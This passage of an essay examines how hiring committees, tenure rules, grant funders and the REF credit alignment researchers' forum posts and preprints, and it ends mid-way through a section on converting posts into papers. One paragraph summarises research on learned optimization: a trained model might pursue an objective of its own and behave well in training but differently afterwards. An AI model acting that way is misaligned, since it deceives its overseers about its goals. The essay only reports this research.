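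Co-authors can help in a similar way. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste, Caccioli and Livan, 2019) compared junior researchers who had published with highly cited scientists with peers who had similar early records but no such co-author. Those with highly cited co-authors kept an advantage for the rest of their careers, and the ones at less prestigious institutions gained most. The study covered cell biology, chemistry, physics and neuroscience, and it measured later success in citations and collaborations, so it does not show that hiring committees reward famous co-authors. It suggests, though, that a preprint with a well-known academic would help someone in her position more than another preprint written inside the non-profit. Readers may credit the well-known co-author with the ideas, but a letter explaining who did what can limit this.

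### The visit and the vote

Perhaps five finalists each spend a day or two on campus. For a few hours, where they published matters less, because the audience can judge the research directly. A well-explained unpublished experiment can impress people more than a poorly explained published one. Candidates need to be able to explain, for example, how they know that a model's behavior was not an artifact of the prompt, and a long comment thread under a forum post is good preparation for such questions.

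The meetings also test whether she has a research agenda large enough for several PhD students. Years of forum posts can help, since many will discuss which problems matter and why, and conference papers have little room for that. Posts can also hurt, because professors look candidates up, and the first thing a sceptical one reads may be a post confidently predicting when humans will go extinct.

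When the department votes after the visits, most of the voters work in other areas, such as databases or computer graphics, and many will have read only the CV and a summary of the letters. Someone is likely to ask whether the candidate will get tenure. The department spends money on equipment and students for a new assistant professor and loses much of it if she is denied tenure, so members want signs that she will publish refereed papers. Her two older conference papers show that she can get through review, and a paper under review at a good conference would reassure them further. The chair then has to defend the choice to a dean who may know nothing about alignment, and "two NeurIPS papers and strong letters" is easier to defend than "an influential series of posts".

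### Citations and software in place of peer review

Citations are the most obvious substitute for peer review, since they show that other researchers found a work useful. Two unreviewed works from the alignment community have been widely cited.

In August 2020 a pseudonymous LessWrong user called nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. A language model of this kind processes text through a stack of layers, and only after the last one does it convert its internal activations into scores for each possible next word. The post applied that final conversion to the activations after every earlier layer:

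scores at layer *l* = *W* · norm(*h*<sub>*l*</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the activation vector after layer *l*, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and *W* is the matrix that turns activations into word scores. The results showed that the model's guess formed gradually from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers adopted the method as a standard tool. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, presented their method as a refinement, because the original often failed on other models.

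*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues, appeared both as a preprint and as a series of forum posts. It argued that training could produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective might differ from the one it was trained on. Such a model might behave well during training and differently afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an ICML paper by Langosco and colleagues, brought a related problem into the refereed literature. It described agents that kept their abilities in new settings but pursued the wrong goal. David Krueger, who had complained about the community's publishing habits, was a co-author.

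Academics have probably cited each of the two unreviewed works hundreds of times. The count depends on the index and is less reliable for the post. Scholarly databases list a preprint within days, but they usually list a forum post only after other works cite it. If those works give the post different titles or dates, its citations can be split across several entries. A candidate who relies on a citation count should name the index and the date.

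The logit lens post was written under a pseudonym, so however often it is cited, it can't help its author until they tell the search committee who they are. Both examples are also unusually influential, and a candidate can't plan on matching them. An ordinary forum post has few or no academic citations.

Literature reviews also affect how visible the work is. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowballing, or following references outward from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383. Preprints could enter only through snowballing. They excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though they acknowledged that both are central places for discussing AI safety in some communities.

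Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged this limitation, and their aim was to show how much safety research exists outside debates about existential risk. But the exclusion still affects job applicants, because a professor who learns the field from this review will read a lot about noisy data and adversarial attacks and won't come across the posts that made some alignment researchers well known among their peers.

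Other reviews choose papers by citations instead of venue, which gives preprints a better chance of being included. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) began with four alignment papers that each had more than 1,000 citations. They collected 576 papers that cited these four, sorted them by citation count and kept the 94 that were about human values. Two of the four starting papers, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, are Anthropic preprints that apparently never went through peer review. This has not hurt their reputation in the field. But they came from large teams at a company with unusual resources, so an individual applicant should not expect a preprint to have as much influence.

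Software is the other serious substitute. Amato and colleagues suggest considering downloads, user numbers and ratings from open-source systems, but they want experts to make the final judgment, noting that someone can write a popular and valuable program without making a significant intellectual contribution. An alignment researcher who maintains a widely used interpretability library therefore needs a letter or short paper explaining what was new in its design. Committee members in biology gave code about as little weight as preprints, and 41% said that judging whether shared code is credible was very or extremely important. Computer scientists are better placed to inspect the code, and some may already use it.

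### Machine learning, mathematics and philosophy

The same application would fare differently in another department. Computer science departments have had to explain even their refereed conference papers to the rest of the university. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) puts refereed conferences first but also lists open-source software, benchmarks and "early dissemination" among ways to share high-impact research, which leaves some room for preprints.

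Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* says the department sends this CRA document to the college's committee so that its members know how to read the record. In *Justification of CS Unit Criteria*, the computer science department at the University of Alaska Fairbanks proposed rewriting rules that had asked for papers in refereed professional journals. Both documents concern decisions after hiring, but they show what a department is prepared to argue for. A department that has to defend NeurIPS to colleagues in other subjects is unlikely to put the same effort into defending LessWrong posts.

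Mathematicians are more relaxed about papers that no journal has accepted yet, because checking a long proof can take referees a year or more. Young mathematicians routinely apply for jobs with several such papers on arXiv, and committees rely heavily on letters from specialists who have read them. In an extreme case, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal, and other mathematicians accepted it after years of checking. An alignment researcher with a difficult theorem in a preprint could get a fair hearing in a mathematics department, where a machine learning conference paper would not help much. But a good deal of agent foundations work consists of proposing definitions and examining whether they capture the right idea, and a mathematician may reasonably ask what the hard result is.

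Leading philosophy journals reject the great majority of submissions, and preprints are less central to philosophy than to machine learning, so the first screening is hard for someone with an informal record. But philosophy job adverts commonly ask for a writing sample, which may be unpublished, and committee members expect to read it closely. A researcher who has written about agency or deception on the Alignment Forum could turn their best post into a thirty-page paper and submit that. The paper would have to address what philosophers have already written on the subject, something forum readers rarely demand.

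## How tenure and promotion rules treat work without peer review

If a computer science department hires the candidate from the previous section, she has about five years to build the record on which the university will decide whether to keep her. At American research universities, that record covers research, teaching and service. Boyce and Aguilera (2021), in *Preparing for tenure at a research-intensive university*, advise new biomedical faculty to start planning for the decision on their first day. Service is work for the university, the profession or the public, such as sitting on committees or giving talks in schools. A forum post has to go under one of these three headings, and it counts for far more as research than as service.

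### The file and its readers

In her sixth year she submits her CV, statements on her research, teaching and service, and a few papers she considers her best. Most universities want the external letters to come from senior academics at arm's length, which rules out her PhD adviser and recent co-authors. The non-profit colleague who recommended her for the job probably doesn't qualify either. A professor who has never met her but built a project on one of her forum posts qualifies, and that professor's letter is the post's best chance of counting as research.

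After the department votes, the tenure file goes to people who mostly can't judge the research but can look up a conference's acceptance rate. They want reasons they can defend, because a tenured appointment may last thirty years and a rejected candidate may appeal. External letters are useful, but the department helped choose who wrote them. Conference referees had no stake in the tenure case, so their verdict looks more independent.

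A department can explain its field's habits in its own written criteria, but those criteria usually need approval from higher levels of the university. The biomedical informatics faculty at Ohio State University approved new criteria in April 2024, and the central Office of Academic Affairs approved them in late December.

### What the written rules reward

Three large studies have compared written promotion rules, and none of them reports how many mention preprints.

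Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues, in *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, collected 864 documents from 129 American and Canadian universities in 2016 and 2017. Among universities of each type, 90 to 95% had documents that mentioned at least one traditional output (books, monographs, journal articles, conference proceedings, presentations or grants). Three quarters of the universities used the word "public", but mostly in connection with service. "Service" appeared within 15 words of "public" 1,170 times, and "research" did so 668 times.

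Citations and similar measures may suit an alignment researcher better. Half of the universities mentioned them, including 94% of the most research-intensive American ones. A widely cited preprint can therefore help a researcher even at a university that has no rule about preprints. A forum post may not help if the department counts only citations in a particular database, as the anthropology department at the University of Utah did.

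Only 5% of universities mentioned open access (work that anyone can read for free) in their rules, and most of those told faculty to be careful about it. Alperin and colleagues think some of the people who wrote the rules confused free access with a lack of peer review. A committee that suspects even a refereed open-access journal of lacking peer review is unlikely to give much credit for a forum post.

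The second study, *Academic criteria for promotion and tenure in biomedical sciences faculties* (Rice, Raffoul and colleagues, 2020), covers universities worldwide. The researchers identified 146 universities with biomedical faculties but could obtain guidelines from only 92. They report that 95% of these mentioned peer-reviewed publications and 3% mentioned alternative measures such as social media attention. Some of the 95% may not have insisted on peer review, because the checklist item was whether a guideline mentioned required publications at all. About a third of the guidelines specified a number of papers, from one in total to 53 in ten years.

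*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers promotion to full professor, a later step than tenure. The study checked 532 policies from universities and government agencies in 121 countries for 30 criteria, weighting the results by each country's number of researchers. Research outputs appeared in 97% of policies and publication counts in about 62%. Detailed forms that used points came with 72% of the policies. These forms put informal work at a disadvantage, because a committee can't easily award points for work the form doesn't list.

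Regional differences suggest that an informal record has better prospects under universities' own policies in the Global North. Of these, 89% included some qualitative judgment of research, such as an assessment of quality that did not depend on metrics, compared with 34% of national policies. The 34% is rough because it comes from only 24 policies. In the Global South, the figure was 61% for both. A committee that has to judge quality can at least read a preprint, while a ministry that counts indexed articles will ignore it. Lim and colleagues also found that upper-middle-income countries relied more on metrics, though a few countries with large research systems drove that result.

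All three teams studied documents, not tenure or promotion decisions. Rice and colleagues warn that universities may depart from their rules in practice, which could help or hurt an unusual candidate.

### Rules for unrefereed work

The wording of individual rules shows how much a forum post's value depends on the employer. Alperin and colleagues quote rules from many universities, including these:

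| University and unit | Country | Year | Treatment of work outside refereed venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, anthropology | United States | 2014 | Self-published and online work may get "little or no stature" as scholarship |
| Guelph, psychology | Canada | 2012 | Popular articles and trade books normally count as service to the community |
| Loyola, environmental sustainability | United States | 2015 | Articles for the general public go under professional contributions, apart from research |
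| Wisconsin–Madison, physical sciences | United States | 2014 | Public engagement is professional service, which can strengthen a case but not be its basis |
| Memorial, whole university | Canada | 2014 | Committees may consider papers in non-refereed journals and unpublished work in progress |
| Windsor, whole university | Canada | 2016 | Publicly engaged academic work in non-traditional venues can count as research |

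Under Memorial's rules, candidates can clearly list preprints and could reasonably list a technical forum post as unpublished research. An anthropologist at Purdue would do better to leave the same post off their list of publications.

Kalamazoo College in Michigan counted work for the public as scholarship rather than service if it came directly out of the person's expertise and involved "the generation of new ways of thinking". Under that test, a forum post that introduces a method for reading a model's internal activations would count as scholarship, but a post that explains someone else's method to beginners would not, however many people read it.

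None of these rules comes from a computer science or mathematics department, and all are at least about ten years old. The Computing Research Association's guidance gives more credit to preprints and software, but it is only advisory. It helps a candidate most in departments that, like Swarthmore's, pass it on to the college committee.

A workshop paper usually adds little to a tenure or promotion case once its conference version exists, because counting both would credit the same work twice. If the paper never had a conference version, reviewers may wonder why. A recent preprint with a hard theorem can count for a lot in a mathematics department, but committees further from the department rely more on letter writers to vouch for the proof.

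### Work from before the appointment

Universities differ on how much they count work done before a candidate was hired. American departments usually look at the whole record but expect the candidate to have kept producing work and developed her own research program since she arrived. Some universities give new hires credit for years in an earlier faculty post, so the tenure decision comes sooner. Three years at an alignment non-profit may not earn that credit, because the job was not academic.

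There is some evidence that committees favor newer work. Lim and colleagues found that 37% of policies included recent publications among their criteria. Other rules set a period of years. The ten-year period that Rice and colleagues found would cover our candidate's whole time at the non-profit, but her preprints still wouldn't count as publications.

If a faculty member submits an old preprint after she is hired and a conference accepts it, it enters her record as a paper published during the review period. A sceptical colleague might point out that she did the research elsewhere, so she can't rely on old preprints for the whole six years. But three nearly finished papers are an advantage in the first two years, while she is writing courses and recruiting students. Her old forum posts can't count this way unless she rewrites them as papers.

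### The campaign to count preprints

The best-known attempt to change how universities judge research is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which came out of a cell biology meeting in 2012. Under one of its principles, universities should make clear that a paper's content matters much more than metrics or the journal's name. A post published by DORA (2018) applied this to preprints, arguing that they have no journal title to sway readers.

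I don't think DORA's principle helps unreviewed work as much as it seems to. Committees take a journal's name as a sign that work is prestigious and that someone checked it, and the principle is aimed at the prestige. A university could follow it completely, ignoring every journal title, and still refuse to count work that no referee had seen.

In 2024 ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes preprints in the life sciences, published a white paper with wording that universities can copy into their promotion rules (Otto, Saikia and colleagues, *Institutional recognition for preprints; policies and practices*). In the ambitious version, committees accept preprints without any peer review "if recently posted". In the easier version, preprints count toward the required number of publications, but only peer-reviewed preprints have the same standing as papers in good journals. Both versions ask authors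 to post under licenses that permit reuse.

Otto and colleagues argue that it is easier to start with promotion than with hiring, because a tenure committee has far fewer files to read and already knows the candidate. They seem right about reading time. But preprints are most useful when someone has not had time to get work through review, and a tenure candidate has had six years. A search committee can forgive a two-year-old preprint from someone just out of a PhD more easily than a tenure committee can forgive a five-year-old one. The phrase "if recently posted" seems to be a concession on this point.

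One compromise is to have experts review the preprint itself, without a journal. DORA's *Preprints in Academic Assessment* describes Peer Community In, a free service whose editors arrange reviews of preprints and endorse the ones they think deserve it. Several French universities count endorsed preprints toward doctoral requirements. *Recommendations for accelerating open preprint peer review*, a 2024 statement, asks universities to consider preprints together with their reviews in tenure decisions and to say so on their websites. These reviews would give committees some of the outside checking they want, but they are still rare. According to Otto and colleagues, only about 3% of life science preprints have been reviewed independently of a journal or through other new publishing models.

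A few universities have changed their procedures. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* (2020) reports that NYU Langone Medical Center added preprints as a possible research output to its promotion and tenure guides in late 2016. In early 2018 UC Davis added a preprints category to its online faculty evaluation database, though this doesn't settle how much credit a preprint deserves. ASAPbio has collected job adverts that invite preprints, including some from Rockefeller University and UC Santa Cruz.

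There is little evidence that evaluators have followed. In a survey that DORA describes, 10 of 15 members of faculty search committees said that committees generally viewed preprints favorably, but that published papers and journal metrics still carried more weight. That is a very small sample, and they were talking about hiring. The larger biomedical survey in the previous section asked about tenure, and more than half of the evaluators gave preprints less credit. Universities don't seem to be giving researchers a clear message either. *An international, cross-sectional survey of preprint attitudes among biomedical researchers* found that respondents had no strong opinion on whether preprints help with promotion or tenure, and that universities had the least influence on their decision to post one. In *Effect of perceived preprint effectiveness and research intensity on posting behaviour*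 (2025), respondents were still asking for authors to receive recognition for preprints.

Most of this evidence comes from biomedicine, where preprints are fairly new. Machine learning departments already treat preprints as normal, so a campaign there would have to reach the college committee and the provost. Even then, new wording in the rules may not be enough. Alperin and colleagues quote the education researcher KerryAnn O'Meara as saying that faculty do not wake up with a new view of their work the day after a college rewrites its definition of scholarship.

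### A new hire who keeps posting

Suppose our candidate publishes ten Alignment Forum posts a year and each takes two working days. Over six years that is 120 days, about half a working year. If her university follows rules like Wisconsin's, all of that work could count as service, which can strengthen her tenure case but can't be the basis of it.

The posts may still help her a good deal in other ways. They can attract PhD applicants who already understand her research, and draw comments that improve a paper before referees see it. They can also make her known to professors at other universities, who may later write her external letters. Those letters count for more than anything she could say about the posts herself.

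How she presents the posts also matters. She could list the ones that became papers only as papers, and mention one or two others in her research statement. Explanatory posts and replies to newcomers can go under service, where a few lines about them may be welcome. Before she settles on this, she should ask her chair how the department has classified such work in the past, preferably in her first year, so that she still has time to write more papers if forum posts don't count.

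## How grant reviewers treat preprints and forum posts

The candidate will start applying for outside grants in her first year as an assistant professor, partly to pay for her PhD students. Many alignment researchers apply much earlier, without a university post. In both cases, the funder checks that the person is eligible and that the application follows its rules on what a CV can contain before reviewers assess the record. A forum post that the rules allow may not improve the score.

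### Who can hold a grant

Public funders mostly give research grants to organizations. A researcher writes the proposal and leads the project as principal investigator, but a university or similar body submits the proposal, receives the money and is responsible for how the team spends it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) normally work this way. So do the research councils within UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which generally expect the lead applicant to be based at an organization they have approved.

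An independent researcher living on a personal grant therefore can't submit an ordinary proposal to any of these funders, and reviewers never see the researcher's posts, however good they are.

The European Research Council, the main European funder of investigator-led research, is more flexible, at least on paper. Under its *ERC Work Programme 2027* (2026), any legal entity in the EU or an associated country can host a project, including a private company. The application must include a binding letter of support signed by the host, and the council may refuse to consider a proposal without one. The applicant doesn't need to work for the host yet. According to the council's *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026), the host must engage the applicant for at least the length of the project, and the council can accommodate self-employed researchers if there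 is a good reason. Its *Webinar on ERC Work Programme 2026* adds that eligible researchers may apply "regardless of current employer or academic path".

For an independent researcher, the hard part is persuading an institution to commit before any panel has looked at the idea. A European alignment non-profit could in principle sign the letter. It would need stable and sufficient resources, which might be difficult to show with four staff and one year of funding, and a formal gender equality plan if it counts as a research organization. The researcher must also spend at least half of their working time in the EU or an associated country, so someone based in Berkeley would have to move or split the year.

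A missing doctorate is a bigger obstacle. The council's Starting Grants, worth up to €1.5 million over five years before additional funding, are for people who defended a PhD within the ten years before 1 January 2027. Consolidator Grants, worth up to €2 million, are for those five to fifteen years past the defense. Other schemes, such as the Advanced Grant for established research leaders, have no such window but expect far more of the applicant. A self-taught alignment researcher in their twenties may therefore have no suitable scheme, even with an excellent project and a willing host.

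Universities can sometimes solve the affiliation problem by giving a researcher an honorary post. The Australian Research Council's *Policy setting* describes a change that lets an honorary academic lead a project if the university confirms that it can manage the governance risks. Honorary posts usually carry no salary, so a department could make someone eligible without finding the money to employ them, though someone there would have to know their work and be willing to ask for the appointment.

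### What an applicant may list

NSF asks applicants for a biographical sketch, a standardized short CV with a section for "products". The current instructions (NSF, 2025) allow up to five products closely related to the proposed project and up to five others. Products must be citable and accessible, and the examples include publications, presentations and websites. An applicant could list a forum post, since it has an author, a title, a date and a public URL.

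Earlier NSF instructions were less helpful. They excluded "unpublished documents not yet submitted for publication" (NSF 2016), which left it unclear whether a forum post counted as published. An applicant worried about a strict reviewer can list an arXiv version instead, if there is one.

The candidate has two conference papers and three preprints, which leaves room for five forum posts, but she should probably add only the one that introduced the method she now proposes to develop. That post would help a reviewer understand the project, while four more on loosely related subjects would make the list look padded.

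NIH is stricter about form. It calls work that is complete and public but not final an "interim research product", and its *Interim Research Products* page gives preprints as a common example. *Reporting Preprints and Other Interim Research Products* (NIH, 2017) allowed applicants to cite such work from the May 2017 deadline onward. The citation must include a digital object identifier (DOI) and state the type of object, and NIH (2017) also asked for version information.

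arXiv gives its papers DOIs, but LessWrong does not normally give them to posts. An author could get one by depositing a copy of the post in a public repository such as Zenodo. The text would still have to be complete, which a long technical post may be and a few paragraphs of speculation are not. These conditions apply to the applicant's own record. NIH had no restrictions on what applicants could cite in the reference section of a research plan, so a forum post could appear there as background. Most alignment projects would not fit NIH's biomedical programs anyway.

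The European Research Council (ERC) began accepting preprints as evidence of past work in August 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *New boost for preprints after acceptance by ERC* (2018). An earlier version of the ERC's rules, *Track record requirements ERC*, allowed preprints only if they were on a preprint server and had a link or DOI. Applicants now list up to ten research outputs of any kind. The CV template in *ERC Consolidator Grant 2026 Part B1* lists preprints, data sets, software and "any other research outputs you deem relevant", which covers forum posts.

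The template also lets applicants explain briefly why each output matters and what they contributed to it. This explanation is essential for a forum post because evaluators will disregard hyperlinks to other documents, according to the council's guide for applicants, and a title and address alone would tell the panel almost nothing. An applicant could write, for example, "This post introduced a test for hidden objectives that two university groups later used." The panel can assess that claim, and a panelist who doubts it can ask about it at interview.

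In Britain, MRC, the medical research council within UKRI, lets applicants cite preprints in grant and fellowship applications and names arXiv among the suitable servers. Many UKRI competitions have also replaced the list of publications with a narrative CV. UKRI's *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)* sets out four parts:

- new ideas, tools, methods or knowledge;
- the development of other people and good working relationships;
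- contributions to the wider research community;
- contributions to users of research and to society.

An applicant can cite a forum post as evidence for a claim in any of these parts. A post that introduced a new technique belongs in the first part, a series that taught newcomers the basics fits the second or third, and a widely read explanation for policymakers fits the fourth. This format suits someone with an informal record better than a list does, because the applicant can describe what happened to an idea without first sorting the evidence by type of publication. Assessors do not count outputs listed in the optional section for career breaks and similar context.

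### Australia's ban on preprints

These permissive rules are fairly recent. In 2021, a stricter rule at the Australian Research Council, the country's main research funder, disqualified 32 applicants. The council had long barred applicants from listing preprints in the CV section of its forms. Times Higher Education's *‘Heartbreak’ as research careers ruined by Australian rule tweak* reported that a little-noticed change to the instructions had extended the ban to the entire application, so even citing somebody else's preprint as background to a project broke the rule. University research offices, which check forms for such mistakes, appear to have missed the change.

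Outside assessors and peer reviewers raised concerns about some applications that cited preprints, according to Research Professional News' *Australian Research Council reviews preprints situation*. The Australian Research Council then ruled 32 of them, worth A$22 million in total, ineligible. All 32 were in the physical sciences and sought funding from two fellowship schemes, one of them reserved for early-career researchers. Machine learning researchers cite arXiv as routinely as physicists do, so an alignment researcher who applied that year would have faced the same risk.

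The protests worked quickly. Australia's medical research funder announced on 23 August that it would allow preprints in its applications from October, as Research Professional News' *Universities urge ARC to review preprints ban* reported. On 14 September the Australian Research Council dropped its ban for future rounds. Under its new position, quoted in Research Professional News' *Australian Research Council ends preprint ban*, preprints would form part of a "holistic assessment" by peer reviewers.

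The council at first insisted that it could not change the rules for rounds that had already closed, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian Research Council abandons preprints ban* (2021). Research Professional News reported in *Australian Research Council confirms Discovery and Linkage rounds not subject to scrapped* that the council later exempted two large schemes whose results were still pending. The 32 disqualified researchers had to rely on an appeals committee, which could examine only whether the council had followed its procedures. Times Higher Education expected most of these appeals to fail.

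The committee upheld all 28 appeals and extended the ruling to the four applicants who had not appealed, according to the Australian Institute of Physics' *Outcomes of ARC Appeals committee on preprints* (2021). Six of the 32 had ranked highly enough to win fellowships, worth A$2.8 million in total. The other 26 were ruled eligible but had scored too low to win one. Science & Technology Australia's *ARC appeals decision a relief; A new delay a concern* (2021) noted that this had been the last chance to apply for three of them, and that the council let them apply again in the next round.

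In September, Times Higher Education suggested that possibly most of the 32 applicants would otherwise have won funding. The final number was six. But those six spent months believing they had lost a fellowship because of a citation, even though nobody had asked whether the preprints they cited were any good.

The ban was unusual, and none of the four funders described above has a similar one now. Even applicants who have succeeded before benefit from reading the current round's instructions, since their research office may also miss a change.

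### How reviewers weigh the record

Applicants can learn much more about what funders permit than about how panels score what they read, and the best clues about scoring are in the scoring procedures.

The European Research Council judges proposals only on excellence. Its panels mainly assess how ambitious and ground-breaking the project is, but also consider the applicant's creativity, expertise and ability to carry it out. At the first step, panel members act as generalists and see only five pages about the project and a CV of up to four pages, though they can ask for specialist reviews. Each panel keeps at most 44 proposals for the second step, when specialists read the full proposal and the panel interviews the applicant.

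If all 28 panels interviewed the maximum number of applicants in the 2027 Starting Grant round, 1,232 people would compete for an expected 373 grants, and about three in ten would succeed. For someone with an informal publication record, reaching the interview is probably harder than succeeding at it, because a generalist reviewer with nine pages to read is unlikely to discover that an unfamiliar forum has a lot of serious work.

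The council's benchmark for Starting Grant applicants is that they should have shown potential for independence, for example through "at least one important publication" as main author or without their PhD supervisor. The benchmark does not mention peer review. A computer scientist on the panel might accept a preprint with 150 citations as important, but a panelist from a field that relies on journals might not. An applicant could remove that doubt with one strong conference paper written without her PhD supervisor, but probably not with ten forum posts.

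Applying too early can also delay the next application. Under the 2027 rules, someone whose 2026 Starting or Consolidator proposal got a B or C at the first step cannot apply at all in 2027. A C in 2025 has the same effect, so the lowest grade bars a researcher for two years. A researcher with one nearly finished paper may do better to wait until a conference has accepted it.

NIH has gone further in judging the project separately from the applicant. Since January 2025, its reviewers have given most research proposals one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They still judge whether the team's expertise and the institution's resources are sufficient, but no longer score them separately. A long list of papers should therefore help less once reviewers accept that the applicant can do the work. But reviewers can still let the publication record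 affect the overall score, and a thin record may make them doubt that the project is feasible.

UKRI's assessors use the narrative CV to inform their judgment of the whole application, and UKRI never asks them to score the CV's parts separately. In some competitions they may use it only to establish that a team is eligible. The lack of separate scores benefits candidates whose strengths are unevenly spread, but it also prevents anyone outside the panel from telling how much a particular forum post helped.

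Reviewers' habits are probably changing more slowly than the rules, since most evaluators in the biomedical survey discussed earlier still discounted preprints. There seems to be no comparable survey of machine learning reviewers.

Preprints and forum posts can help an application more in the project description than in the CV. Proposals usually need preliminary evidence that the idea could work, and reviewers can judge a clear result wherever it first appeared. An experiment from a forum post may persuade a reviewer who would have ignored the post in a list of outputs, if the proposal shows the result in a figure and explains the method in two sentences.

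### The Research Excellence Framework

When hiring researchers, British university departments also consider what work they could submit from them to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national review of university research last held in 2021 and next due in 2029. The government's funding bodies use the results to distribute roughly £2 billion a year.

In 2021 departments submitted an average of two and a half outputs for each full-time researcher, with one to five from each person. Expert panels graded the outputs from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigor. In England only three- and four-star work earns funding, and four-star work counts four times as much as three-star work.

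The REF does not require peer review. In 2021, working papers, reports, software and websites were eligible if they contained original research and were publicly available. A department could have submitted a long forum post presenting a new interpretability method. Panels were also told not to rely on journal impact factors.

Few departments would want to submit unrefereed work, because they have to predict its grade first. Colleagues usually read the possible outputs, often outside their own specialty, and estimate how many stars each would get. Acceptance at a leading conference gives them some reassurance about a paper, but with a forum post they have to rely on their own judgment, and the department's money is at stake. The panels may be quite open-minded about unrefereed work, but they can grade only what departments submit.

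The small number of outputs the REF requires does help researchers with few publications. Two and a half outputs over seven years is far fewer than most machine learning researchers produce, so a department gains little from someone's fifteenth average paper. For REF purposes, an alignment researcher who turns three of their best ideas into excellent papers could be as valuable to the department as a colleague with forty papers.

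### Funders of alignment research

Foundations and public programs that specialize in alignment care much less about affiliation and academic form, which is one reason researchers can go years without a refereed paper.

In 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) requested proposals for technical AI safety research, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas. Applicants began with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, which is enough for an idea and a sentence or two about the applicant but not for a publication list. Coefficient Giving also has separate career development and transition funding for individuals who want to move into work on global catastrophic risks. This funding can cover a period of independent study, and applicants do not need a university to receive the money for them.

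The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often to individuals, for work that reduces catastrophic risks from AI and other sources. Its grantmakers have sometimes published their reasons, which show that they weigh informal writing differently from university reviewers. In 2019 one of them explained a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, then a PhD student, partly by praising the reviews of mathematics textbooks he had posted on LessWrong. The reviews contained no new research, but they showed that he was methodically teaching himself what he needed to work on alignment, which is useful evidence about someone at the start of a career. University reviewers would rarely see such posts, and their scoring criteria would have no place for them.

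This kind of judgment depends on grantmakers who already read the forum. They can recognize good work early, but they can also overrate people who write in a familiar style about familiar problems. An academic with ten refereed papers and no LessWrong posts might reasonably wonder whether forum writers now have the advantage.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is closer to a conventional research funder. The institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with partners including companies, charities and other public funders. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and computing resources. Its research agenda ranged from complexity theory and game theory to cognitive science, because the institute wanted to attract people who had not worked on alignment before. Reviewers for a program like this need to assess mathematicians who have never heard of the Alignment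 Forum, so they can't rely on a reputation earned there.

A researcher with no employer should contact the program before drafting a proposal. Even when a government funder welcomes researchers from outside universities, it usually requires an organization that can sign the agreement and account for the money. A common solution is fiscal sponsorship, in which an established non-profit receives the grant for the researcher and handles the accounts, often for a percentage of the money. Philanthropic funders are used to this arrangement. A public funder may not accept it, because it wants the signing organization to take responsibility for the research as well as the bookkeeping.

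## What it takes to turn a forum post into a publication that counts

The candidate's forum posts would count for much more with universities and grant panels if she turned the best of them into papers. This means rewriting a post, then releasing it as a preprint or publishing it in an archival venue. Authors usually follow the order below, though many skip the workshop, and few need both a conference and a journal.

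| Step | Main cost | Gatekeeper | Usual failure | Credit gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | From a few dozen hours to about 150 | The author and co-authors | The result still reads like a post | None yet |
| arXiv | Under an hour, once the paper looks like one | An endorser, then moderators | Rejection as a blog post or an unreviewed essay | A citable, indexed preprint |
| Workshop | A short version, a fee and travel | Organizers and a few reviewers | The author never writes the full paper | A line on the CV |
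| Conference | More experiments, and about four months per attempt | Reviewers and an area chair | Rejection, then resubmission elsewhere | Full credit in computer science |
| Journal | Months to more than a year | An editor and referees | Rejection for being outside the journal's scope | Full credit in most disciplines |

### Rewriting the post

The best record of how much work rewriting takes comes from a paper by Issa Rice and David Manheim. Issa Rice had written an Alignment Forum post about why people work on agent foundations, which tries to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner would behave. Manheim, who thinks alignment researchers undervalue papers, pushed for an arXiv version. He later guessed that the post had taken at most 50 hours. Issa Rice estimated that the writing alone took less than 20, but most of the reading and thinking had happened during another project.

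Issa Rice logged 89 hours converting the post for publication. Manheim estimated that he had spent another 20 to 60 hours himself, and that the total was close to 150. That is three or four weeks of full-time work on an argument that was already public, and at least twice as long as the post had taken to write.

Manheim thought much of this time had improved the work, because they added text, figures and citations. He saw no such value in switching to a more scholarly style, or in struggling with page margins and the code that draws diagrams. Neither of them logged the two kinds of hours separately, so the share spent on format alone is unknown. The two kinds of work can also overlap. Authors add citations partly because the format requires them, but looking for citations is also how they find out that someone else had the idea first.

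Other conversions suggest that the work required depends on how closely the original post already resembles a paper. Manheim also worked with Scott Garrabrant on a paper about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimize for it. Garrabrant had posted a list of the ways this happens. Discussing it took around 50 hours, and extending, typesetting and polishing it took about another hundred. The paper was cited seven times in its first year and about 50 more times over the next few years.

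A much bigger project on modeling the risks of advanced AI cost less to convert. Manheim's team had spent roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours on the research and a series of posts. They paid an editor a couple of thousand dollars for what was probably a few dozen hours of work, left the diagrams as screenshots and put the report on arXiv without typesetting it again.

These estimates date from around 2022. Language models can now convert a post into LaTeX, the typesetting language that most machine learning papers use, and draft the code for its diagrams in minutes, so formatting probably takes much less time. The author still has to work out which objections a stranger would raise and run any experiments needed to answer them.

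### Getting onto arXiv

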